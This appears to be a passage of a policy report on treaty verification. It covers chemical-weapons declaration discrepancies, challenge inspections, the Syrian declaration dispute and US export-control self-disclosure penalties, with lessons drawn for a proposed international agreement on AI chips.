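In the North Korean case, the IAEA both checked the accounts and demanded entry to the suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, mostly splits these jobs. The Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), asks states to correct late, incomplete or inconsistent declarations. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation under Article IX and request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The Secretariat deals with hundreds of mismatched figures a year, but no state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection.

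### Corrections to routine declarations

The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with the fewest peaceful uses, while industry trades Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Each year, states declare the previous year's production and trade. In 2024, 102 states submitted this declaration, but only 76 met the deadline (OPCW, 2025). Since 2007, the Executive Council, a body of member states that oversees the Secretariat, has asked states to give warning if they expect to be late. States were about as punctual the next year, but only Denmark had given such a warning by the deadline (OPCW, 2025). Unexplained lateness is therefore too common to be much evidence of cheating.

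Incomplete declarations are common too. OPCW inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024. After 108 of those visits, more than half, they recommended that the state add information to its declaration, although some of the gaps were probably trivial. Eleven visits left issues that needed further attention, but inspectors recorded no "uncertainties". Three of the plants were not subject to inspection, but errors in the declarations had made them look as if they were.

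The Secretariat also compares what the exporting and importing states declared. It calls a mismatch a "transfer discrepancy", although both figures are declarations that nobody has yet checked by observation. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another. Of these, 807 were above the declaration thresholds, and 567 of those (70 percent) had discrepancies, involving 89 states.

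A difference between two countries' declared trade figures counts as a discrepancy if it exceeds the declaration threshold for the chemical, a criterion recorded in the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008). The threshold is 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on the subgroup, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. Because these amounts are fixed, a small percentage difference can exceed the threshold when the volume of trade is large. If two countries trade 10,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, a difference of just over 0.3 percent is enough.

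Many causes of transfer discrepancies are mundane. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing errors, liters entered as kilograms, and the whole weight of a mixture entered instead of the weight of the scheduled chemical in it. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause a discrepancy in both years. An exporter may also name a country that the cargo only passed through.

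National reporting rules can create a mismatch even when nobody makes a clerical error. In one of the OPCW's examples, an importer declares 2.6 tonnes of a chemical that has a 1-tonne threshold. The exporting state declares only the 1.2 tonnes sold by one company, because its law applies the threshold to each company separately and the others each sold less than a tonne. A smuggler who split an order among several small companies would produce the same figures.

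Until 2008, states had no common understanding of what "import" and "export" meant in their declarations. The guidelines they adopted that year define both as physical movement between states and exclude transit. But the guidelines are voluntary, and 15 years later the importing and exporting states' declarations still did not match for most of the larger transfers.

Schedule 1 transfers match much more often. States declared 29 of them for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had reported 28. This is an easier test, since it shows only that both sides reported the transfer, and there were very few transfers. Still, states notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer individually, while they declare Schedule 2 and 3 trade as annual totals. Individual notification would probably work better for an agreement on AI chips. If exporters and importers both listed serial numbers, inspectors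 could see which chips were on only one list. If they had only two annual totals that differed by 40, they would not know which chips to check.

### How a transfer discrepancy closes

The Secretariat writes to the states involved, and they can reply on a form that lists possible causes of the discrepancy. If a state selects "drafting error", its new figure automatically amends its declaration. If it selects a year-end shipment as the cause, the Secretariat subtracts the amount shipped from the discrepancy without changing the declaration.

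States can fill in the form quickly and without being accused of anything, which presumably makes them more willing to answer. But under the guidance, they are asked for a cause and a quantity, not for invoices or shipping papers. A state trying to hide a diversion could call its figure a typing error and enter the one its trading partner had declared. The two figures would then match, and the Secretariat would need another source of information to detect the diversion.

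A partial explanation can also be enough to close a case. In another of the OPCW's examples, one state declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the importer declares 20. The exporter then discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap falls from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the Secretariat stops treating it as a discrepancy even though the last 15 tonnes are unexplained. Under a similar rule for chips, an operator missing 40 could find 25 of them in a storeroom and have the case closed, because the other 15 would be below the draft treaty's threshold of 16. It would be safer to use the threshold only to decide which cases to open, and then require an explanation of the whole gap.

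States can also choose "not identified", which means they have checked their records and stand by them. If both sides do this, the mismatch remains unexplained. The OPCW's account of the 567 discrepancies does not include how many states replied or how many cases they resolved, so it is hard to judge how well the system works.

### Asking another government

Article IX covers doubts about whether a state is complying with the Convention. Under it, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve such doubts by exchanging information and consulting each other (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). This is an expectation more than a strict duty, and the same sentence preserves their right to request a challenge inspection.

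A state can ask another government for clarification directly or through the Executive Council. If it goes through the Council, the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, forwards the request, and the other state must reply within a set period. If the answer is inadequate, a group of experts can examine the matter. The state that asked can then take its concern to a special session, where other governments consider it.

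A challenge inspection can cover any site in another member state, declared or not. Only inspectors specially designated from among those who do routine inspections may carry one out, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. A request does not need the Council's approval, but the Council can vote to block it. To stop a challenge inspection, a state would therefore have to persuade other governments, whereas North Korea could block a special inspection by withholding its agreement.

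Direct questions do not always get useful answers. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting at which American officials raised China's possible development of aerosolized fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. The American concern was largely about research at military institutes, so China's reply could be true without resolving it.

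### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

By 2002, some officials and analysts feared that the challenge inspection would lose credibility if nobody used it. OPCW reports no requests for one in 2024. The Secretariat keeps inspectors trained to conduct one, and the Director-General updated the Council on their readiness in July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

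A lack of suspicion does not explain the lack of requests. At the end of 2023, the United States formally considered Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria to be in noncompliance with the convention. It also said it could not certify that China was complying. Governments rarely publish their reasons for not doing something, so explanations have to rely mostly on what they did instead.

One explanation is that making a request is politically risky. It amounts to a formal accusation, forces other governments to take sides, and could lead the accused state to respond with a request of its own. The U.S. State Department says it prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases, which fits this explanation. But the United States already accuses these countries publicly, so embarrassment about accusing them can't be what holds it back. It also hasn't always been waiting for talks to finish. Its last direct exchanges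 with Iran about treaty compliance were in 2001 and 2004 and resolved none of the issues.

Fear of an inconclusive result explains some cases better. Part of the American case against Iran is that Iran did not declare chemical weapons it sent to Libya during a war that ended in 1987. Inspectors are unlikely to find those weapons in Iran today. Another part concerns research on anesthetics as weapons, but a laboratory might hold the same substances for medicine. States also disagree about whether the treaty allows police to use toxic chemicals of suitable types and quantities, as China, Iran, Russia and Syria argue, and laboratory samples cannot settle that legal question.

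Even good access may leave doubts. Syria's declaration was incomplete, and a dedicated team was investigating it. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research center in 2018 and still could not resolve the issue after their visit in November 2024. A government that requested a challenge inspection and got a similarly inconclusive result would have used up its strongest measure. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could cite their report for years.

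States also have less confrontational options, such as asking the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. Ukraine did this in 2024 after an incident near its front line. The team received a grenade shell and two soil samples that Ukraine had collected, and checked the digital files and the record of who had handled the evidence. Two laboratories working separately found CS, a tear gas, and the OPCW published the report at Ukraine's request. The visit did not need Russia's cooperation because it took place on Ukraine's territory. But the laboratory results could not show what Russia had in its stores, which is what a challenge inspection would be for.

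Other measures bypass fact-finding. The United States imposed sanctions on an Iranian defense group in 2020 and led an effort to clarify the rules on anesthetic-like weapons in 2021. The UK government used its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* to press Sudan to release the findings of its own investigation into reports of chemical weapons use. Such pressure requires little of the accuser and carries no risk of an inspection report that finds no violation.

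The last two explanations fit Burma least well. The United States believes that Burma failed to declare a former mustard gas plant near Tonbo, and most of the original buildings are still there. Inspectors would know where to go and would have a good chance of finding traces. The United States also stopped raising the matter privately with Burma after the military coup of February 2021, and Burma did not attend the treaty's annual conferences from 2021 to 2023. Still, nobody has requested an inspection, which suggests that governments worry about the political consequences or do not consider a production program from the 1980s urgent enough.

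### What a clarification procedure has to settle

An agreement on AI compute would first have to settle who may request clarification. Questions about chip counts should probably come from the inspectorate, because it can query every mismatch without singling anyone out. But suspicions about undeclared sites often come from a government's intelligence. If only states can raise them, the record of challenge inspections suggests they may stay silent. If the inspectorate raises them, the accused state can object to its sources, as North Korea did. An agreement could let both raise them, so that neither governments' reluctance nor objections to the inspectorate's sources would be enough to prevent a question.

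The rules also have to state what the question and the answer must contain. To request clarification, the Secretariat needs only a difference above a threshold. Under Article IX, states are supposed to discuss "any matter which may cause doubt about compliance". That low bar seems right for a question, but an inspection should require more. The exchange over fentanyl shows why a request should specify what would count as an answer. A request about 40 missing chips could ask for their serial numbers, shipping papers and current locations. An operator that replied with a general account of its inventory system would then clearly have failed to answer.

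States declare chemical trade once a year, so the Secretariat may not learn of a mismatch in January's trade until more than a year later. A small hidden cluster could finish a prohibited training run in that time, so an AI agreement would need faster reporting as well as shorter deadlines for answering clarification requests.

A state's silence is hard to interpret without other evidence. At the end of 2023, Tonga had still not submitted an initial declaration that was due in July 2003. The State Department treated this as a reason to encourage Tonga and did not list it as noncompliant. Burma also failed to declare something, but in that case the United States had evidence of an old weapons plant. A procedure could treat a missed deadline as a breach of the duty to answer and let the inspectorate move to the next step automatically, without presuming that the state has something to hide.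 A small government with no one to fill in the forms could then accept help or a visit.

Finally, states can use questions to harass each other. In 2020, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, for which the United States blames Russian security officers, Russia proposed "consultations" with Germany and asked for biological samples. Al-Bab's blog article *Syria faces chemical weapons deadline* (2020) casts doubt on the sincerity of Russia's interest in cooperation, since Russia had repeatedly denounced the OPCW. Banning questions from states under suspicion would go too far, because some of them would be innocent. Limiting what states can demand when they ask a question, and requiring them to explain why they are asking, would do less damage.

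The vote to block a challenge inspection also guards against frivolous requests, although an accused state's allies could use it to protect a real violator. Apparently no state has ever requested a challenge inspection in more than 25 years, so negotiators should probably worry more about having too few inspections than too many.

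## Syria's chemical declaration and the Declaration Assessment Team

Under President Bashar al-Assad, Syria answered questions about its chemical weapons declaration for more than ten years, but the OPCW never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete. Syria partly cooperated with inspectors, meeting them regularly, letting them visit sites and take samples, and amending its declaration about 20 times. Its case is therefore a good test of how much inspectors can learn by asking repeatedly. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites and archives, so inspectors could begin checking his government's answers against them.

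### A declaration that kept growing

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people. According to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria joined to avert threatened airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The chemicals left the country for destruction in 2014, and the OPCW verified that the 27 facilities had been destroyed.

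This work covered only what Syria had chosen to declare. In 2014 the OPCW set up the Declaration Assessment Team to find out what was missing from the declaration. The team interviewed Syrian officials and scientists, asked for documents, visited sites and sent samples to laboratories. It then compared each answer with the physical evidence and Syria's earlier answers.

These methods exposed different kinds of gaps, and al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* describes several of them. Syria's own records listed larger amounts of some chemicals than it had declared. Almost three years into the process, laboratories had detected four chemical warfare agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained. On one visit, inspectors noticed gas cylinders by a road behind a declared production facility. Syria said it had already declared them, but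 by then it should have destroyed everything it had declared.

By May 2026, the OPCW had raised 26 issues with Syria and resolved seven, leaving 19 open, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Nineteen were also open in late 2020, so inspectors raised as many new issues as they closed between those dates.

*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) counts 20 amendments to Syria's declaration by October 2024, in which Syria acknowledged previously undisclosed parts of its program. The number alone is ambiguous, because an honest government that kept finding old files during a civil war would also have to keep correcting its declaration. Who found the errors matters more. Syria made many of its amendments after inspectors had discovered something, whereas a government searching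 its own archives in good faith should have reported some omissions before anyone asked.

### Explanations that changed with the evidence

Most public details of the disputed sites come from Colum Lynch, a journalist who obtained a confidential report by the team and wrote about it in *Foreign Policy*. His article, which al-bab summarizes, therefore reflects the inspectors' view of the exchanges.

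One of the sites was al-Sayed, an underground facility west of Homs. Syria said it had meant to mix the nerve agent sarin there and fill munitions with it, but had never completed the project. Inspectors then found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil. Officials replied that international sanctions had forced them to install used equipment, which was presumably contaminated. They also suggested that trucks moving equipment out of reach of opposition fighters had carried traces on their tires. The inspectors found neither explanation scientifically plausible. The officials then recalled a top-secret experiment ten years earlier, in which an attempt to combine sarin and another nerve agent, VX, in one warhead had ended in a large spill. They could not provide any original documents about it.

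Inspectors can test explanations like these. If the equipment had been used at another facility, residues there should match. If tires spread the contamination, it should be heaviest where trucks drove. A spill from the experiment might have left traces of VX as well as sarin. The order of the explanations was also suspicious, because the officials mentioned the experiment last, even though a failed experiment with two nerve agents would be much easier to remember than the history of some used equipment.

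At Hafir 1, another underground site, inspectors found sarin in equipment for mixing the agent and pouring it into ballistic missiles. They also found ingredients of VX, which Syria had not initially acknowledged using there. Again, the officials' explanations changed and often contradicted one another.

Syria also had trouble explaining quantities. According to al-bab, officials once said that research had used up 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard, which causes severe burns, and 15 tonnes of nerve agent. Together, these would equal about 6.5 percent of the chemicals Syria declared. The inspectors found this hard to believe, because research requires only tiny amounts. Inspectors can't measure material that was supposedly used up in research, so this explanation could cover almost any missing amount, as waste entries can in a nuclear plant's accounts. The inspectors also doubted Syria's claim that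 it had converted about 2,000 chemical shells to other purposes before using or destroying them, since the conversion would hardly have been worth the effort.

Syria had agreed to keep the remains of destroyed munitions and production equipment for further investigation, but when inspectors visited, the remains were gone. A military official later told them he had sent the remains to a local smelting company, which melted them down.

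The team could challenge these explanations partly because chemical weapons leave residues. At the Barzah research center, for example, the chemical that inspectors detected in 2018 may have formed when a nerve agent reacted with water. AI chips leave no such trace in an empty rack. To test an explanation given years later, inspectors of AI chips would need records made at the time, such as readings from a sealed power meter or photographs of serial numbers.

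### How strongly the signs pointed to concealment

Most of the signs could also have had innocent causes. During Syria's civil war, units moved equipment in a hurry and records could burn. Officials who had to explain a sample from a site where they had never worked might guess, then guess again when inspectors rejected the first answer.

A simple calculation shows how strongly repeated failures of this kind suggest concealment. Suppose that an honest state's explanation fails a check one time in three, because people misremember, and that a dishonest state's explanation fails two times in three. Each failure then doubles the odds of concealment. If inspectors initially put the chance of concealment at 1 percent, three failures raise it to only about 7 percent, and seven raise it above 50 percent. These figures are invented, and inspectors had reason to start with a much higher suspicion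 of Syria, which had built a secret weapons program. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If they all stem from the same burned archive, seven failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Inspectors should therefore look for evidence that an honest state would be very unlikely to produce. Lost records can explain a wrong total, but not sarin ingredients in the soil or sarin attacks in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. If Syrian forces carried out those attacks, Syria had kept some of its sarin or the means to make it, or had rebuilt that capability. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, so using the attacks as evidence depended on establishing who was responsible for them.

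### The 90-day demand

In 2018, OPCW member states created an Investigation and Identification Team to determine who had carried out chemical attacks. In April 2020, when Syria's declaration had been in question for six years, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) attributes the escalation that followed to this finding, not to the dispute over incomplete documents.

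In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and its production facilities;
- resolve every open issue about its original declaration.

Syria had done none of these things when the 90 days ended. But the demand was a poor test of honesty. Syria could not declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks without admitting to the attacks. If the investigators had been wrong, an innocent Syria couldn't have declared those facilities either, so its failure to declare them added little to the evidence. Resolving every open issue also required the inspectors to accept Syria's answers, and required records that may no longer have existed. The Council could have learned more by also demanding specific items that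 an honest government would probably have, such as purchase records for the equipment at al-Sayed or the names of the people who installed it.

In April 2021, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat, suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold OPCW offices. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way. Eighty-seven states voted in favor, 15 voted against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained, according to an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria remained bound by the treaty and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

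Despite the suspension, Syria met none of the three demands while Assad was in power. This isn't surprising, since losing a vote in The Hague probably hurt his government much less than admitting that it had used sarin would have. The suspension did put most voting states on record against Syria, and the OPCW could later offer to lift it for a more cooperative government.

### What open access revealed

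The OPCW's Director-General went to Damascus in February 2025, two months after Assad fell, and inspectors began visiting sites in March. That June, the OPCW transferred the Declaration Assessment Team's work to a new Office of Special Missions. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) reports that the new authorities did not know what their predecessors had left out of the declaration. They could give inspectors access to sites and files, but the inspectors still had to work out where to look.

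Assad's government had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW had information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. At that rate, 100 locations would include about 20 that Syria should have declared. The true number could well be lower, because inspectors probably started with the most suspicious places. Suspicions about a site can also turn out to be wrong, as inspectors learned in Iraq.

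The visits produced physical evidence. Samples taken at one undeclared location in April 2025 contained signs of nerve agents. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in samples from decaying barrels buried elsewhere, and a second agent in further samples. Inspectors also interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of sealed boxes of documents.

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors visited undeclared locations in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. The OPCW reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Reuters of more than 70 rockets and bombs, ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment, and hexamine, a stabilizing chemical (quoted in al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects*, 2026).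 Investigators had earlier linked hexamine to the sarin used at Ghouta and Ltamenah. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the bombs were the type used in the 2017 attacks at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets the type used at Ghouta.

Years of questions and samples had convinced inspectors that the declaration was incomplete, but they had lacked proof of this kind. The OPCW's May report contains no finding about intent, although Abdulghany writes that the OPCW had confirmed a "deliberate fraud". A local commander might have kept a few bombs without telling the officials who wrote the declaration, but that seems unlikely to explain munitions at several sites, especially given the equipment and chemicals found separately. The captured documents may show who knew about the munitions and when.

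Russia disputed that the finds vindicated the OPCW. UN News' *Syria* reports that Russia's delegate at the UN Security Council questioned in June how quickly the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame. In September, Russia told the Council that the matter could have ended much earlier if the OPCW had acted in good faith. That claim is hard to reconcile with the discovery of the weapons, since Assad's government could have ended much of the dispute by declaring them.

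The finds also leave some of the oldest questions unanswered. The United States described the bombs and rockets due for destruction as empty. In June 2026, Syria added to its declaration one production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and the two storage facilities where it was keeping the new finds. None of this obviously explains what happened to the 15 tonnes of nerve agent that Assad's government said it had used in research. Nineteen issues were still open on June 29, the same number as before the discovery.

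Some of these discrepancies may never be resolved. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Katoub doubts Syria will ever have a completely accurate declaration. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from other groups, and may have destroyed evidence that inspectors needed. Syria's foreign minister also blames land mines and the old government's hiding or destruction of records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

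Evidence has also gone missing under the new government. In early 2026 Syria's army opened an investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Inspectors lost material they might have wanted to examine, as they had with the remains that went to the smelter. But the new government disclosed the investigation in its monthly report to the OPCW, sent the preliminary findings and promised more. A disappearance alone is therefore weak evidence of a government's intentions, and inspectors can learn more from how the government responds.

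Unlike most governments, Syria's new one could expose the old violations without incriminating itself, and it wanted sanctions lifted and better relations with the West. Inspectors gained access because the government changed, not because of any step in the OPCW's procedure. An AI inspectorate couldn't count on such a change, although new managers at a data center company might have similar reasons to report what their predecessors had hidden.

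### Restoring Syria's rights

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after it had met all three demands from 2020. This condition made sense while Assad was in power, because his government presumably knew what the declaration had left out. It made much less sense for the new government, which was cooperating but did not have that knowledge. The new government could have opened every site in the country and still failed to resolve an issue if the only person who understood it had died.

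In November 2025, member states let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights based on progress, and said this would not set a precedent. The Council did so by consensus on July 9, 2026, with 19 issues still unresolved. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the Council was rewarding Syria's "constructive engagement" and its willingness to destroy the hidden stockpiles. Syria's duties to declare and destroy any remaining weapons did not change.

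Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid such an exception by setting separate conditions from the start for restoring a state's vote and for closing its declaration. A state might regain its vote by giving inspectors access to sites, documents and witnesses, while its declaration stayed open until the inspectorate was satisfied with it. The risk is that a state would cooperate fully only at sites where it had nothing to hide. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the sites, and the state could not regain its vote by providing documents alone.

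In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the OPCW's first such verification for Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November they identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The OPCW then ran short of money, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the Director-General planned to pause operations in December, including the deployments to Syria.

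## Voluntary self-disclosure and reduced penalties

Assad's government made many of its corrections only after inspectors had found something. Inspectors would learn more if parties reported their own errors first, but parties need a reason to do so. American authorities encourage voluntary self-disclosure by companies, usually by lowering the penalty when a company reports its own violation before the authorities learn of it.

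A company that exports AI chips may have to deal with three of these authorities. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions. The Justice Department's National Security Division handles criminal violations of either.

### What counts as voluntary

Under BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, a company gets credit for disclosure only if it reports before any US agency has both learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry into it. OFAC is stricter and gives no credit if any federal, state or local agency had already discovered the violation or a closely related one, even if nobody was investigating it. OFAC also gives no credit if an official suggested that the company report.

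Both agencies require senior management to authorize the disclosure. An employee who went to BIS without that authorization could have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme, but the company would not have earned a reduced penalty. An AI agreement would therefore need separate protection for informants.

A company that discovers a significant violation should notify BIS as soon as possible, and then has 180 days to submit a full account with the names of everyone involved and the supporting documents. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. A company that misses the deadline can lose its penalty reduction, though missing it is not a further violation. OFAC also generally wants a detailed report within 180 days, according to Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026).

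For AI chips, 180 days would be too long to wait unless the chips were switched off. In that time, about 160 undeclared H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run. BIS has a rule that partly deals with this problem. A company that knows goods were exported illegally generally needs permission to use, sell or repair them, but it only has to notify BIS to bring them back to the United States. A similar rule for AI chips could require an operator that finds undeclared chips to switch them off at once, but leave it free to move them into a declared facility.

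The Justice Department adopted a new policy on corporate self-disclosure on March 10, 2026. Ten days later, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it confirmed that the policy covers export controls and sanctions. Previously, a company that disclosed a violation, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could expect an agreement not to prosecute and no criminal fine. Steptoe's *DOJ confirms new corporate enforcement policy applies to export control and sanctions* explains that the department now presumes it will decline the case instead.

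Companies that narrowly fail to qualify can still get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the usual range, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*. An earlier version of the policy, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities*, offered this option to companies that had aggravating circumstances or had not reported reasonably promptly.

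### Minor errors and deliberate silence

BIS has a separate track for minor or technical violations, such as an immaterial error in an export filing. A company can list several of them in a spreadsheet and submit it once a quarter. BIS generally responds within 60 days, either taking no action or sending a warning letter. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the company can skip the five-year review unless officials ask for it, as they will if they suspect something more serious.

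Operators of AI chips could report mistyped serial numbers and late repair entries in the same way, perhaps with the 90-day register updates in the draft treaty. Inspectors would have to add up these reports over time, as they would with claimed chip failures, so that an operator could not use them to hide the gradual removal of chips. BIS also treats the inadvertent loss of records through fire, flood or malware as a minor violation. An AI inspectorate should be more cautious, because a lost register may have been the main evidence of where the chips were.

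If a company finds a significant violation and chooses not to report it, BIS treats that choice as an aggravating factor when setting the penalty. This gives companies a reason to report what they know but could also discourage them from looking for violations. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* partly addresses that problem by having officials also consider what managers should have known and whether the company had an adequate compliance program.

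Some evidence suggests that the stricter treatment of non-disclosure worked. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to encourage self disclosures* reports BIS's claim that its policy changes led to nearly 30 percent more disclosures of significant violations. By contrast, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod clarifies self disclosure policy* reports that the faster track for minor cases had not noticeably changed the number of disclosures by the time BIS announced its policy on non-disclosure. But the 30 percent figure is BIS's own, and companies may also have had more violations to report.

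### One sale in the penalty matrix

Suppose a company sells 32 H100s for $1 million to a buyer under US sanctions. OFAC bases the starting point for the fine on whether the violation was egregious and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. A case is more likely to be egregious if the company acted deliberately or recklessly, or if its managers knew what was happening. OFAC also considers the harm done and the company's size and experience.

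The maximum fine under the main sanctions law is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so here it is $2 million. The $377,700 figure comes from OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It still applied in 2026 because the government canceled that year's adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains. The table compares OFAC's starting penalties with the ones BIS could use if the same sale broke export controls.

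| Type of case | OFAC | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $188,850 | Up to $500,000 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $377,700 | Up to $1 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $2 million | Up to $2 million |

If a seller voluntarily discloses a non-egregious violation involving a $1 million sale, OFAC starts with half the value of the sale, $500,000, but caps the base penalty at $188,850. If the seller doesn't disclose it, OFAC sets the base penalty from a schedule, which reaches its maximum of $377,700 for any sale of $200,000 or more.

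Disclosure halves the penalty, but a finding that the case is egregious multiplies it by more than five. If a company disclosed a violation and officials then judged it egregious, the penalty would start at $1 million, compared with $377,700 for an undisclosed violation that isn't egregious. A company that is unsure how officials will judge its conduct may therefore be afraid to report it.

The penalty also depends on the number of violations. If the company had made ten separate sales of $100,000, the penalty for undisclosed violations that weren't egregious would start at $200,000 for each sale, or $2 million in total. An AI agreement would have to state whether 40 missing chips count as one violation or 40. BIS generally treats compounded clerical errors as related, which seems a sensible model if all 40 are missing because of one faulty spreadsheet.

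Officials can then adjust the figure. OFAC generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, and 25 to 40 percent if the company cooperated substantially but did not disclose the violation. Cooperation alone could reduce the $377,700 to between about $227,000 and $283,000. A company can therefore wait to see whether anyone catches it and still get much of the discount by cooperating.

### Disclosure in recent cases

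BIS can still fine a company in the chip industry that reports its own violations. It fined Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, even though Exyte had disclosed its violations. The law firm Troutman concludes that BIS will penalize disclosed violations closely tied to major policy concerns such as semiconductors, particularly if the company's compliance program was weak. Troutman warns that if officials punish such disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to resolve problems internally.

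A company that does not disclose its violations can pay far more. In 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, an investment firm outside the chip industry, $215,988,868 for egregious violations it had not disclosed, according to Torres Trade Law's *OFAC Launches New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal*. Disclosure halves the starting penalty in an egregious case, so it could have saved the firm about $100 million.

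A reduced penalty would probably have done little to persuade Hao Global, the company in the Texas smuggling case, to disclose its violations. Buying chips for buyers in China seems to have been most of its business, and disclosure would have meant giving that up. Leniency works better for a large company that has made a mistake, or has found a few employees breaking the rules, and wants to keep operating.

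### When disclosure pays

Suppose a company cares only about the fine. It should disclose if

p × F > D

where p is the chance that the authorities would otherwise find the violation, F is the full penalty, and D is the reduced penalty. When disclosure halves the penalty, as in OFAC's matrix, it pays only if the chance of detection is above 50 percent.

If the chance of detection in the non-egregious example is 10 percent, silence has an expected cost of $37,770, while disclosure costs $188,850. OFAC would have to reduce the penalty by more than 90 percent to make disclosure cheaper, or by more than 95 percent if the chance of detection were 5 percent. Disclosure also brings lawyers' fees and the risk that a five-year review will uncover more violations.

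Companies disclose anyway, partly because fines are not their only concern. Prosecutors may decline a criminal case against a company that discloses, and an employee might report the violation first. Harsher penalties for silence also make disclosure worthwhile at a lower chance of detection. Under BIS's limits, a company that disclosed a violation that was not egregious could face up to $500,000. If it deliberately stayed silent and this helped persuade officials that the case was egregious, it could face up to $2 million. At those maximums, disclosure costs less on average if the chance of detection is above 25 percent.

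The incentive to disclose depends on the chance of detection over the whole time a violation could come to light. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster each quarter, independently of earlier quarters, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding it within five years. An operator that expected to hide the cluster that long would do better to disclose it in return for a 50 percent discount on the penalty. An operator that needed the cluster for only six months would face about a 10 percent chance of detection, too low for the same discount to make disclosure worthwhile.

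### Discounts that are too generous

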